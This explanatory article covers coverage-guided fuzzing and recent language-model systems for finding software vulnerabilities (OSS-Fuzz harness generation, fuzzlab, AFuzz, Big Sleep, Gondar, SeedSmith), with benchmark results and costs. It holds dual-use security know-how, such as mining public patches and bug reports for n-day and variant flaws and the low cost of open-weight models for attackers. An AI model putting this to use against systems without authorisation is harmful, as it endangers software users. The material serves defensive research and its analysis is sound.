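# AI-guided fuzzing and software vulnerabilities: what it gives defenders and attackers

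## What is fuzzing, and why can both sides use it?

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is an automated way to test software. A tool called a fuzzer runs a program on very large numbers of unusual inputs, such as damaged image files or garbled network messages, and records which ones make the program fail. Companies, open-source projects and academic researchers use it mainly to find programming errors that could weaken security. It suits browsers, document viewers, media players, encryption libraries and other software that reads complicated data from untrusted sources.

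An input that crashes a program has put it in a state its programmers did not plan for. Often the crash is the only damage, but sometimes the person who made the input can control what happens next and read private data or take over the machine. A fuzzer runs the same way whether its operator wants to fix the program or break into it.

### One campaign, step by step

Suppose a program opens electronic greeting cards. Every card file begins with the four letters CARD. The next byte, a number from 0 to 255, gives the length of the message. The message follows, sometimes with a picture. The last four bytes hold a checksum, a number that the program recomputes from the rest of the file to detect damage. The parser, the part of the program that reads the file, checks the four letters, then the checksum, and then copies the message into a space that holds 100 characters. The bug is that the programmer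 forgot to make the parser reject lengths above 100.

Before a fuzzer can test a parser, somebody has to write a harness, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the parser. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives a real example from the image library libpng, where the harness loads and processes PNG files made by the fuzzer. However long the fuzzer runs, it tests only the code that a harness calls.

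The tester then supplies seeds, the starting inputs that the fuzzer will alter. The collection of seeds is called the corpus. For the card program, one valid card with the message "hi" would be enough. *american fuzzy lop*, Google's documentation for the AFL fuzzer, recommends files under one kilobyte and advises against using several seeds that exercise the program in the same way.

The tester also compiles the program with markers at its branch points, the places where execution can go one way or another. The markers let the fuzzer record the route each input takes. Coverage is the share of the program's code that the tests have run.

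AFL then repeats a process called coverage-guided fuzzing. It takes a file from its queue, trims it to the smallest version that produces the same behavior, and makes many altered copies by flipping bits, overwriting bytes, and deleting or duplicating blocks. It runs the program on each copy. If a copy makes the program take a route not seen before, AFL adds it to the queue as a starting point for further changes.

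The feedback makes the search far faster. If the tester has no valid card and supplies eight bytes of junk, blind guessing produces the letters CARD about once in 256⁴ (4.3 billion) tries. But if the parser compares the letters one at a time, a file that begins with C gets one branch further than the others, and the fuzzer keeps it. If the fuzzer then sets one random byte of the eight to a random value, it gets the next letter right about once in 2,048 tries, so all four letters take roughly 8,000 tries if it always works from its latest success. Fuzzers often execute hundreds or thousands of test cases per second, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. At a thousand per second, the guided search takes about eight seconds, compared with about fifty days for blind guessing.

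Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, demonstrated the effect on real software in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave the fuzzer a text file containing the word "hello" and pointed it at a program that opens JPEG images. The program immediately rejected the file because its first bytes were wrong. Starting from that file, the fuzzer built valid JPEG files, though not necessarily pictures of anything, as Gutmann recounted in a 2016 article for USENIX, the computing systems association.

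The checksum is a harder obstacle. Almost any change to the message in the valid "hi" card makes the checksum wrong, and the parser rejects the file. The parser compares all four bytes in one step, so a nearly correct checksum follows the same path through the code as any other wrong one, and the fuzzer has no partial success to build on. Getting a single altered message through takes another 4.3 billion tries on average. Within minutes the fuzzer has triggered every kind of rejection, and coverage stops growing. It still hasn't run the code that handles pictures, and it has run the code that copies messages only on "hi".

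AFL's documentation lists this among the tool's known limits, together with encryption, digital signatures and compression. Testers usually get around it by removing the check from the test version of the program. The fuzzer then finds the bug quickly, because more than half of the possible values of the length byte are above 100.

Even then the program might not crash, because the extra characters can land in neighboring memory while the program keeps running. Testers therefore add a sanitizer, which *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes as a tool that the compiler builds into the program to detect memory errors as it runs. The sanitizer stops the card program at the first illegal memory access, and the fuzzer saves the card as a crashing input.

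High coverage does not guarantee that a fuzzer finds the bugs in the code it runs. In an example from GitHub's article, a fuzzer executed a web-server function 1,910 times without a failure, although the function divides by zero when one field of the request equals exactly 4,312. The fuzzer had never tried that value. Longer inputs make such bugs harder to find by chance, since a file of *n* bytes can take 256ⁿ different forms.

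### From line noise to OSS-Fuzz

Programmers were already feeding random punched cards to their programs in the 1950s, but the word "fuzz" comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin. The idea for the project came on a stormy night, when one of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line. Rain interfered with the line and added stray characters to the commands, which crashed ordinary programs. To study this, Miller, Fredriksen and So wrote a generator of random characters and used it to test 88 standard programs on seven versions of the UNIX operating system. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989) reports that on any given version, roughly a quarter to a third of the programs they tried crashed or hung.

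Their test for failure was deliberately crude. A program failed if it crashed or hung, and passed if it ended normally, even if its output was nonsense. But the results already had implications for security, because one of the bugs came from the same programming practice as a security hole that the Internet worm of 1988 had used to spread.

Zalewski released AFL in November 2013. It used coverage feedback and needed almost no configuration, and people soon used it widely. *American fuzzy lop*, the project's home page, credits it with finding flaws in Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari, OpenSSL and well over a hundred other programs. AFL also has an experimental mode that can test programs without their source code, though it takes two to five times as long to run. This mode is useful to attackers and outside researchers, who often have only the finished product. Google archived its copy of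 AFL in March 2024, but development continues in a community successor, AFL++.

In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source projects continuously. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported that in its first five months the service covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion test inputs a day and found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. As of May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page said the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. If the 50,000 bugs include the 13,000 vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the bugs affected security, roughly the same share as in 2017.

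*Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service covered 1,320 projects by August 2025. Developers supply the harnesses and build instructions. Google's machines rebuild each project (once a day by default), fuzz it, and automatically report any defects to the developers. To narrow down which change introduced a bug, the system reruns the crashing input on older versions of the code, halving the range of versions each time. It also reruns old crashing inputs on new versions to check that the fixes still work. Language models have helped with the harnesses since 2023 (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*).

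Enrollment in OSS-Fuzz can give a false sense of security. GStreamer, which handles media files on many Linux desktops, had been in the program for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had two active harnesses and around 19% coverage, whereas OpenSSL had 139 harnesses and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. The researcher also found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library that Ubuntu's document viewer installs by default. The OSS-Fuzz build had left it out. Anyone can look up a project's coverage, so attackers can see where the defenders have not searched.

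### From bug to installed update

A crashing input comes early in a longer process. The table follows a flaw from the programmer's mistake to the user's machine.

| Stage | What it is | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | An error in the code | A programmer introduces it, usually by accident |
| Crashing input | An input that makes the program fail or sets off a sanitizer | Whoever runs the fuzzer, defender or attacker |
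| Vulnerability | A bug that lets someone break the program's security under realistic conditions | An analyst on either side works out whether the bug qualifies |
| Exploit | A working means of using the vulnerability to gain access or control | An attacker, or a researcher who wants to prove the danger |
| Report | An account of the flaw sent to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software | The finder writes it; the maintainer checks whether it is real, new and serious, which is triage |
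| Fix | A change to the code that removes the flaw | The maintainer, sometimes starting from the finder's proposal |
| Installed update | The repaired version running on users' machines | Distributors package it; users and administrators install it |

The greeting card example shows why the first few stages take effort. Cards with lengths of 101, 150 and 200 all crash the program because of the same missing check, so somebody has to group the three inputs as one bug (deduplication). The tester had also removed the checksum test, so the version users have would reject all three cards until somebody gave them correct checksums. A misplaced write to memory may or may not give an outsider any control. According to AFL's documentation, it is hard to tell whether some crashes are exploitable without a lot of debugging and code analysis.

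Up to this point, a defender and an attacker do the same work with the same tools. After that, an attacker needs only one usable flaw, an exploit for it, and secrecy, while a defender has to get every serious flaw reported and fixed, and get the fix to users in an update. Most of that work falls to people who did not run the fuzzer.

Checking whether findings are real can by itself delay fixes. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which its staff had reviewed about 6,000. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports to six projects. In both cases, the findings came from models that scan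 code. A fuzzer's findings are easier to check because each comes with an input that makes the program fail. Kilian and Ingram put OSS-Fuzz's rate of false alarms near zero, but they concede that finding more vulnerabilities adds to the maintainers' burden. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached AI-written patches to some of its reports.

A fix doesn't protect users until it reaches them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that exist in a project's main code but not in its released version. Bressers writes that looking for such gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. In open-source software the fix is public, so an attacker can read it, work out what was wrong, and attack people who still run the old version. Security workers call this kind of flaw an n-day, meaning a vulnerability that is publicly known and usually fixed, but still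 present on machines without the update. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet.

People who find flaws usually handle this danger through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish the details after a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first. Secrecy gives the maintainer time to work, and the deadline discourages delay. According to Kato and colleagues, OSS-Fuzz publishes its findings once it has confirmed a fix or 90 days have passed since detection. An earlier version of Google's instructions allowed 30 days after a fix was released, within the same 90-day limit, which gave users some time to install the update. An attacker who finds the same flaw has no disclosure deadline and no reason to tell anyone.

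### When more crashes help, and whom

A better fuzzer gives more crashing inputs to whoever runs it. Whether that leads to earlier repairs or easier attacks depends first on which side searches the code sooner. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of OSS-Fuzz with very different results. Ding and colleagues studied 23,907 bugs and found a median of 5 days between a bug's introduction and its detection. Keller and colleagues studied 44,102 reports and found that the median bug lived for 324 days. Both found that the median repair took less than a week after detection. Any long exposure therefore came mostly before defenders knew of the bug. Faster searching by defenders would shorten that period, but attackers who searched faster could exploit the bug during it.

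A maintainer also gains something from nearly every real bug, including one that only makes the program stop, while an intruder who wants data or control can use far fewer. About half of the bugs that Ding and colleagues studied mainly affected availability, through crashes, timeouts or exhausted memory. Defenders can therefore use more of the bugs that fuzzing finds, but this does less to prevent break-ins than the count suggests, because an attacker may need only one good vulnerability.

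The last condition is how fast fixes reach users. Suppose the greeting-card company finds the missing length check a week after a programmer introduces it, and the program updates itself overnight. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer a month later gains nothing from that bug. But if users have to install the update themselves and take half a year to do it, the attacker can use the published fix to find the bug while their copies are still vulnerable.

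## What does a language model add to a fuzzer?

In the greeting-card example, a person still had to write the harness, choose the first card, remove the checksum test and group the crashing inputs. A language model, trained on large amounts of text and code, can do many of these jobs. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which models write harnesses, generate structured inputs and work out which values would get past a check. It also lists recurring faults, including harnesses that don't work and inputs that are too similar.

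A language model's effect on fuzzing depends on how much of the search it controls. In Google's OSS-Fuzz, the model writes the harness and an ordinary fuzzer then runs it. In fuzzlab, a Polish system, the model also manages the campaign as it runs, within limits set by ordinary code. In AFuzz, a South Korean research system, the model decides where to look and what to try.

### Writing the harness

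Google (2023) reported that OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of the average project's code. The best way to raise coverage was to add harnesses, which maintainers, often volunteers, had to write by hand. Google's team tested whether a language model could write them instead.

A tool called Fuzz Introspector first found promising code that the existing harnesses hardly reached. A control program sent the model that code and some details about the project, and the model wrote a harness. If the harness didn't compile, the control program sent the error messages back to the model for a corrected version. Once the harness compiled, the fuzzer ran it and the control program measured whether coverage had grown.

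At first the harnesses did not compile. After the team reworked its requests several times, coverage rose by 1.5 to 31 percentage points, depending on the project. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a library that reads XML files, where coverage rose from 38% to 69% of lines. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do the same. In the encryption library OpenSSL, a model-written harness reached code that no earlier harness had covered and rediscovered a known vulnerability.

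By January 2024 the system was adding coverage in 160 projects, but the model had not produced any working harnesses for some others. Google then indexed the projects' code so that each request could include the relevant definitions and existing tests, which left the model less to guess. It also gave the model more of a developer's job, having it correct mistakes that appeared only when the harness ran, then examine the crashes from a longer run and look for their cause.

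In November 2024 Google reported that the model-written harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects and had led to 26 vulnerability reports. The projects had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades. Google reported it on September 16, and a fix came out on October 16. As far as Google could tell, the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

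That is about one vulnerability for every 14,000 newly covered lines, and fewer than one for every ten projects. Not all of the 26 came from new coverage. In cJSON, another library, a model-written harness found a vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness already tested. The same lines can behave differently under different settings, so a second harness may be useful even where coverage looks complete.

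The 2024 plan also included repairing bugs. OSS-Fuzz now attaches patches to some reports. These come from CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that uses the crash details and surrounding code to look for the cause. Kilian and Ingram write that it handles only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects for now, and that Google engineers review its patches during the trial phase. Other groups now write harnesses much faster. FuzzingBrain (2026), a project that builds fuzzing tools, produced 472 harnesses for the Chromium browser and its bundled libraries in two weeks. It reported 30 vulnerabilities, 16 of which the developers had acknowledged by the end of April.

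According to SC Media, Google also planned to let the system report vulnerabilities without human review. False crashes make that risky. For example, a greeting-card library's manual might tell programmers to open a card before asking for its picture. A harness that doesn't open the card first may crash every time, even though the library has no bug. *SAFuzz* (2026) attributes many false crashes from Google's generated harnesses to such misuse, and cites FalseCrashReducer, a 2025 follow-up by Amusuo and colleagues that adds input limits to the harness. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) tested several improvements, including better access to the project's code and a check for made-up definitions, on 243 OSS-Fuzz targets. These changes raised the success rate by about 20%, but the model still misused some libraries.

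*FuzzAgent* (2026) found that between 94% and almost 100% of the crashes reported by three earlier tools were false. The FuzzAgent tool compares each crash with the library's documented rules, which reduced the share to 20% (26 of 128). In 12 of the 26 cases it failed to find the relevant rule, and in eight it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A different model, GLM-5.2, judged 14 of those 20 correctly. The other six of the 26 passed all the researchers' checks and were dropped only after the maintainers responded.

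Harnesses already in use have faults too. FuzzingBrain audited 586 of them in 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and filed 53 corrections. Repairing broken harnesses exposed two real bugs.

### Running the campaign

*Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, starts from the observation that preparing to fuzz takes much more work than fuzzing itself. CERT Polska's fuzzlab automates both. Ordinary Python code calls the language model for particular jobs and controls when a campaign ends.

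An operator starts a campaign with one command. Fuzzlab checks that the machine is ready, then measures every function in the project, for example by how heavily it uses dangerous memory operations and how often programmers have changed it recently. Statistical models, separate from the language model, use these measurements to rank the functions by how likely they are to contain security bugs. The language model can then write harnesses for high-risk functions that lack one.

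The campaign normally runs for ten rounds. In each round, a standard fuzzer such as AFL++ runs for a fixed time, and harnesses that keep finding new paths get more time in the next round. The software discards crashes whose error traces match an earlier one. The language model judges whether each new crash is a real bug or the fault of the harness, and fuzzlab groups the crashes by cause and drafts reports for the maintainers. If a harness crashes immediately, finds no paths or stalls early, the model uses records of the failure to rewrite it. In late rounds, when random changes no longer produce anything, the model also proposes inputs that follow the file format.

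The language model also monitors the fuzzing for problems such as a sudden drop in coverage, and either attempts a repair or proposes a change to the procedure. CERT Polska attributes the system's reliability to the narrow limits on what the model may do. The operator can use any language model, including one running on local machines.

In the three weeks to May 12, 2026, fuzzlab tested 50 open-source projects and recorded more than 100,000 crashes. Deduplication reduced these to 696, so over 99% were repeats. CERT Polska lists 550 of the 696 as real and 141 as false. The language model judges whether a crash is real during the campaign, so the figure of 550 probably reflects its verdicts more than confirmations from maintainers.

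Two of the published findings were serious. One, in Oracle's VirtualBox, could let software inside a virtual machine break out into the computer running it. VirtualBox's code detected the invalid value but only logged a warning and continued. Oracle has released a fix. The other let a remote attacker stop a web server protected by ModSecurity, a widely used web firewall. The same error appeared in three files, probably because a programmer had copied it. These cases show that the system can find serious flaws, but not how much the language model contributed, since the system also used fuzzers and statistical ranking. CERT Polska still calls fuzzlab a proof of concept.

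A model can also supply the fuzzer's seeds. Team Atlanta's *MLLA* describes one part of the system that won AIxCC, a US government competition in automated bug-finding and repair. MLLA's agents, language models that use software tools over many steps, read the program, look for places where untrusted data could do harm, and write short programs that generate inputs. These generators can recompute a checksum after every change, which removes the obstacle that stopped the greeting-card fuzzer. An ordinary fuzzer then uses the generated inputs as seeds and alters them further. Team Atlanta says MLLA helped find at least seven vulnerabilities in the final. The team can't give an exact figure because it had switched off its own logging to save money.

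### Leading the search

In AFuzz, the language model chooses where to search for bugs. Park and Yun (*Agentic Fuzzing*, 2026) tested it mainly on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. AFuzz uses reports of past bugs as seeds instead of input files. Park and Yun collected 3,146 reports from Chromium's public bug tracker, on the theory that past mistakes are a good guide to where programmers have made similar ones.

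Four agents work on each report in turn. The first reads the report, the fix and the developers' discussion, and explains what went wrong. The second searches V8 for other places where the same thing could happen and writes a hypothesis for each. The third writes and runs test programs, revising them until one demonstrates the bug or the agent gives up. The fourth reruns the successful test and rejects results that depend on switching off V8's protections. A person can then check the finding before sending it to Google.

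One of the old reports concerned Maglev, a compiler inside V8 that stored a count in 16 bits. Sixteen bits can hold numbers only up to 65,535, so a count of 65,537 becomes 1 and later code works with the wrong number. AFuzz used that report to find the same mistake in Turboshaft, a different part of V8's compilers. A fuzzer that made small changes to the old test would not have found the new bug, because the test was in JavaScript and the bug needed WebAssembly, another format for web programs. Google has fixed the bug and paid an $11,000 bounty for it.

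AFuzz also has its own version of coverage, a list of the places and ideas it has already investigated. Before it tests a new idea, it looks for earlier entries within 20 lines of the same place in the code, and a smaller model checks whether the idea is new. It picks each new report to be as different as possible from those it has already processed. Choosing reports this way reduced repetition, but in a small trial it found no more bugs than choosing them at random.

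Park and Yun ran AFuzz for about a month between February and April 2026, covering about 750 of the 3,146 reports. It found 40 bugs, three of which others had already reported. V8's developers had fixed 28 by the time of writing. Four of the bugs earned $35,000 in bounties, and two received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Most of the others were correctness errors with less effect on security, and six affected only experimental features.

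The old reports seem to matter a good deal. AFuzz found nine bugs with them in three runs costing about $1,000 each, and two bugs without them in three similar runs. Dividing the work among four agents is harder to justify. On 100 reports, the four agents found nine bugs for $2,846, while a single agent with similar instructions found eight for $1,189. Results also vary from run to run. When Park and Yun reran the four agents five times on reports that had led to 21 known bugs, the agents found the bug again in only 32 of 105 attempts, so a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no bugs.

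A bug report about one product can also help find bugs in competing products. AFuzz used 100 V8 bug reports to search each of two other JavaScript engines, and found five bugs in SpiderMonkey, which Firefox uses, and 14 in JavaScriptCore, which Safari uses. Anyone can read those reports, and Park and Yun worry that attackers could use the same method. Their main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model. Two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did much worse. Gemma 4 found no bugs using 100 reports, and GLM-5.1 found one using 27.

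### How a code-reading agent differs from a fuzzer

A fuzzer runs thousands of inputs without any information about what the program is for, while a code-reading agent starts from a possible flaw in a particular piece of code and runs a few tests to check it. Despite its name, AFuzz is closer to a code-reading agent, because it would have no way to search without its language model. OSS-Fuzz and fuzzlab would still have a working fuzzer without theirs.

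Big Sleep is Google's best-known agent of this kind. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) traces the agent's history from the harness-writing work of 2023 through Naptime, a 2024 project that gave models tools for vulnerability research. Since April 2026, Big Sleep has reviewed V8's new code once a day and written a test for each bug it suspects. Fuzzilli, Google's fuzzer for JavaScript engines, runs continuously on the same code.

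*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the vulnerabilities that Big Sleep and Fuzzilli reported between April and September 2026. Big Sleep found 45 that led to a fix, and Fuzzilli found 37. Before Groß removed duplicates and reports that needed no action, Fuzzilli had 178 reports and Big Sleep had 95. About a quarter of the reported bugs appeared on both lists, though experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 suggest the overlap could be nearer 60%. Even at the higher figure, each tool finds a substantial number of bugs that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both.

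In one comparison with AFuzz, Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours, and it found nothing. But Google already runs Fuzzilli on V8 continuously, so there was little left for a short extra run to find.

Both kinds of tool usually prove a bug by making the program fail. An agent's explanation can be convincing but wrong, and running a test is a quick way to check it. pancake, who maintains the software analysis program radare2, received 372 reports from Anthropic's code scanner in one email (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). The reports included inputs that reproduced the problem and crash logs from a sanitizer, and pancake spotted no false positives.

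The explanation can still save work. When AFuzz reported a bug that V8's own fuzzers had found a day earlier, a developer thanked Park and Yun for the report, because the fuzzers had produced a crash but no explanation of it.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Suppose the greeting-card program lets senders lock a card with a password, but a programming mistake lets a blank password open it too. A fuzzer could try a blank password in its first minute and still miss the bug. The card would open just as it does with the correct password, and the sanitizer would detect no misuse of memory, so the fuzzer would move on to the next input.

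Programmers call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines it as software breaking the implicit rules about how it should work. In software testing, an oracle is whatever detects that a run has gone wrong. Crashes and sanitizers work as oracles for almost any program, because no program should misuse memory. But the rule about locked cards applies to only one program, and perhaps nobody wrote it down.

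A tester can write such a rule and check it after every run. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) applies this approach to bugs that bypass the barriers browsers put between websites. Drescher expects logic bugs to get more attention as programmers move to languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. Besides crashes, AFuzz accepts a wrong result as proof of a bug if the result contradicts the JavaScript specification, but few programs have a specification that detailed.

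Code-reading agents have an advantage here because they can infer from the code and its documentation what a program ought to do. In early 2026 a Gemini-based agent found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the part of Chrome that displays web pages could have used it to make the rest of the browser read files on the user's computer. Browsers also read local files for ordinary reasons, so such a flaw need not cause a crash. Anthropic tested four ways of using models to find logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best. But when an agent infers what a program ought to do, a test can show only that the program does something else. Someone who knows the software may still have to judge whether the inference was right.

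## Do model-guided fuzzers find more than ordinary ones?

In a controlled test on Java programs, a model-guided fuzzer triggered 41 of 54 known vulnerabilities, while the ordinary fuzzer inside it triggered eight when run alone. Other comparisons show smaller gains, and in one the language model mostly made the fuzzer worse.

The discoveries in OpenSSL, VirtualBox and V8 don't show whether model-guided fuzzers find more bugs than ordinary ones, because ordinary fuzzers were rarely run on the same code with the same time and money. A controlled comparison runs every tool on the same set of programs with known bugs and counts how many bugs each one triggers within a stated budget.

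### Eight vulnerabilities against 41

Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison for Gondar, their fuzzing system for Java, in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*. An early version of Gondar was part of the winning entry in AIxCC.

Java blocks most misuse of memory, so serious flaws in Java programs often involve a dangerous operation, such as running a system command, opening a file or rebuilding an object from stored data. Security researchers call the place in the code where such an operation happens a sink. Suppose a Java version of the greeting-card program saves each picture under a file name that the card supplies. A malicious card could supply the name of a file outside the pictures folder, and the program would overwrite that file. This wouldn't crash the program, so Jazzer, the leading fuzzer for Java, has sanitizers that monitor sinks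 and report when the input controls the operation.

The test set contained 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. Nineteen were published vulnerabilities, 20 came from AIxCC, and the researchers planted the other 15. They ran Jazzer with three processor cores for 12 hours on each of 53 harnesses, and it triggered eight of the vulnerabilities. They then gave it 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing, and it triggered the same eight. Fuzzers tend to gain less and less from extra machines. Half of the targets had reached 95% of their maximum coverage within 15 minutes.

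Gondar also ran Jazzer on three cores for 12 hours, with language models alongside it. It triggered 41 vulnerabilities with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 with OpenAI's GPT-5. Even with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest of the seven models, it triggered 26. Fleischer and colleagues call these vulnerabilities "exploited", but they mean only that an input set off one of Jazzer's sanitizers in a test, not that anyone used it to break into a running system.

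### Reaching the code and triggering the flaw

To trigger a vulnerability of this kind, a fuzzer has to make the program run the sink and control what happens there. In the card program, reaching the sink takes a valid card with a picture, and triggering the flaw takes a file name that leads out of the folder. Even the large Jazzer run never reached the sinks of 25 vulnerabilities. It reached the sinks of another 21 without triggering the vulnerabilities, and in 18 of those cases the input had to follow a particular format or meet several connected conditions. Random changes rarely meet such requirements, as with the greeting card's checksum, because most of them produce a file the program rejects.

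Gondar gives each of the two jobs to a separate agent. Before the agents start, a code-scanning tool lists every sink of the relevant kinds, 8,262 in total across the 22 projects. Simple checks discard sinks that appear only in test code, that receive only fixed values or that the harness can't reach. A language model then discards the remaining sinks it judges safe. With GPT-5, this process left 383 sinks, including 52 of the 54 vulnerable ones.

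The exploration agent reads the functions between the harness and a sink, then writes a short program that generates an input. A debugger shows how far toward the sink that input got, and the agent uses this to try again. The exploitation agent takes inputs that have reached a sink and revises them until one triggers a sanitizer or the agent runs out of attempts. Jazzer runs throughout, mutating the inputs both agents produce and passing inputs that reach a sink to the exploitation agent.

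Fleischer and colleagues ran their system with GPT-5 and switched off one agent at a time to see how much each contributed. The complete system reached 42 vulnerabilities and triggered 37. Removing the exploration agent cut the number reached to 29, the same as Jazzer on 50 cores, and removing the exploitation agent cut the number triggered to 18.

Together, the agents and the fuzzer Jazzer found seven vulnerabilities that neither found alone. One was in Apache ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. According to Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, the agent wrote archive files that were nearly right, and Jazzer altered them until one triggered the sanitizer.

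Gondar missed 11 vulnerabilities regardless of which model it used. Triggering most of them required an unusual variation on a common file format, one format embedded in another, or a complicated file combined with several steps in the right order.

### What the next vulnerability costs

Fleischer and colleagues priced the processor time at Amazon's rates and added the fees for the models. The last column of this table is each total divided by the number of vulnerabilities.

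| Set-up | Vulnerabilities triggered (of 54) | Total cost | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | $98 | $12 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 29 | $148 | $5 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 (open-weight) | 35 | $392 | $11 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 | $66 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |

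The leading models in the test, all from 2025, cost between $66 and $74 per vulnerability. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in February 2026, cost about $11 and found 85% as many vulnerabilities as the best of them. It often needed more attempts. Of 88 routes to a sink, GLM-5 solved 32 with its first input and another 12 after feedback from the debugger, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 48 with its first input and 5 more later.

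The cost of each additional vulnerability rises steeply, which the averages don't show. Adding GPT-OSS-120B to the short Jazzer run finds 21 more vulnerabilities for about $50, or $2.40 each. Moving up to GLM-5 finds six more at about $41 each, and moving from GLM-5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro finds another six at about $443 each. An attacker who finds one usable flaw can stop at the cheapest model, GPT-OSS-120B, which no provider can switch off. A maintainer has to pay for the more expensive models as well, and even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 of the 54 vulnerabilities remain unfound.

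These figures are useful for comparing tools, but they don't predict the cost of finding a new zero-day. Every project in the test contained at least one vulnerability, and Gondar's operator tells it which categories of flaw to look for. On ordinary code, much of the money would go on searches that find nothing. The totals also exclude the work of writing harnesses.

### Giving an ordinary fuzzer better seeds

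Gondar uses models throughout the campaign, while SeedSmith, a system for C and C++ programs, uses them only before fuzzing begins. An operator names a function that might contain a bug, and one agent reads the code to work out how an input could reach that function and make it crash. A cheaper model then writes seed-generating scripts, which it tests and revises for up to ten rounds. An unmodified fuzzer starts from the resulting seeds.

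Zhu, Gritti and colleagues (2026) tested SeedSmith on 115 bugs from ARVO, a collection of memory errors that OSS-Fuzz had found in real projects. They ran each set-up ten times, each for 24 hours on one core. AFL++ triggered 26 of the bugs with the standard seeds and 38 with SeedSmith's seeds added. AFLRun, a fuzzer that steers toward a chosen function, went from 37 to 44. Sixteen of the bugs were triggered only with SeedSmith's help.

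OSS-Fuzz had already found all 115 bugs, so a long campaign on Google's machines could find those 16 even though a day's fuzzing on one core could not. For bugs that a fuzzer could trigger with or without SeedSmith's seeds, the seeds produced crashes about 1.5 times as fast with AFL++ and 1.7 times as fast with AFLRun, but chance could explain both differences. With SeedSmith's seeds, AFL++ also missed five bugs that it had triggered from the standard seeds alone.

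Zhu and colleagues ran a second test on 23 bugs from Magma, a widely used set for comparing fuzzers. Four fuzzers between them triggered 22 with SeedSmith's seeds and 20 without. With the seeds, AFL++ produced its crashes 11.5 times as fast on average, but that average depends almost entirely on five bugs for which the model's seed crashed the program before the fuzzer had changed anything. Zhu and colleagues count each of those crashes as taking one second, which leaves out the roughly 11 minutes SeedSmith needs to prepare seeds for a target. On the other 15 bugs that AFL++ triggered, their published times work out to an average speedup of only about 1.2 times.

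The Magma gain therefore comes mostly from a few bugs that the model triggers directly. One of the five was in Poppler, a library that displays PDF files. The agent found that one function could leave a blank entry in a list and that another read the list without checking for blanks. It wrote a PDF that produced a blank entry, and Poppler crashed on the first try. AFL++ had not triggered that bug from the standard seeds in ten runs of 24 hours each. The average cost was $5.28 per target, which is cheap even if successes like this are only occasional.

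However, both tests gave SeedSmith a good part of the answer by naming the function where the known crash occurs. Someone looking for a new flaw has to find that function first. Zhu and colleagues did use SeedSmith in the AIxCC final with a component that confirmed the targets, and they report that its seeds helped fuzzers reach seven zero-days.

### Models in the fuzzer's inner loop, and models alone

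SeedSmith and Gondar both leave the rapid guessing to the fuzzer. In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) had a language model alter inputs during the campaign. AFL++ can run more than 3,000 inputs a second, far more than their models could write, so it continued with its own random changes whenever no model-written input was ready.

None of the four open-weight models tested on FuzzBench, Google's standard set of programs for comparing fuzzers, consistently beat plain AFL++. After four hours, Llama 3.3 with no examples in its prompt had covered more branches than AFL++ on five of the 26 targets listed. About 35% of the requests to the model timed out.

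Some of the losses look like engineering faults. On the database SQLite, the combined system covered 26.91% of branches after one hour and still 26.91% after four, while plain AFL++ rose from 46% to 63%. The combined system's fuzzer had apparently stalled, which would have hidden any benefit from the model's suggestions. The four models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. Even so, the experiment shows that adding a model can make a fuzzer perform worse if the two are badly matched.

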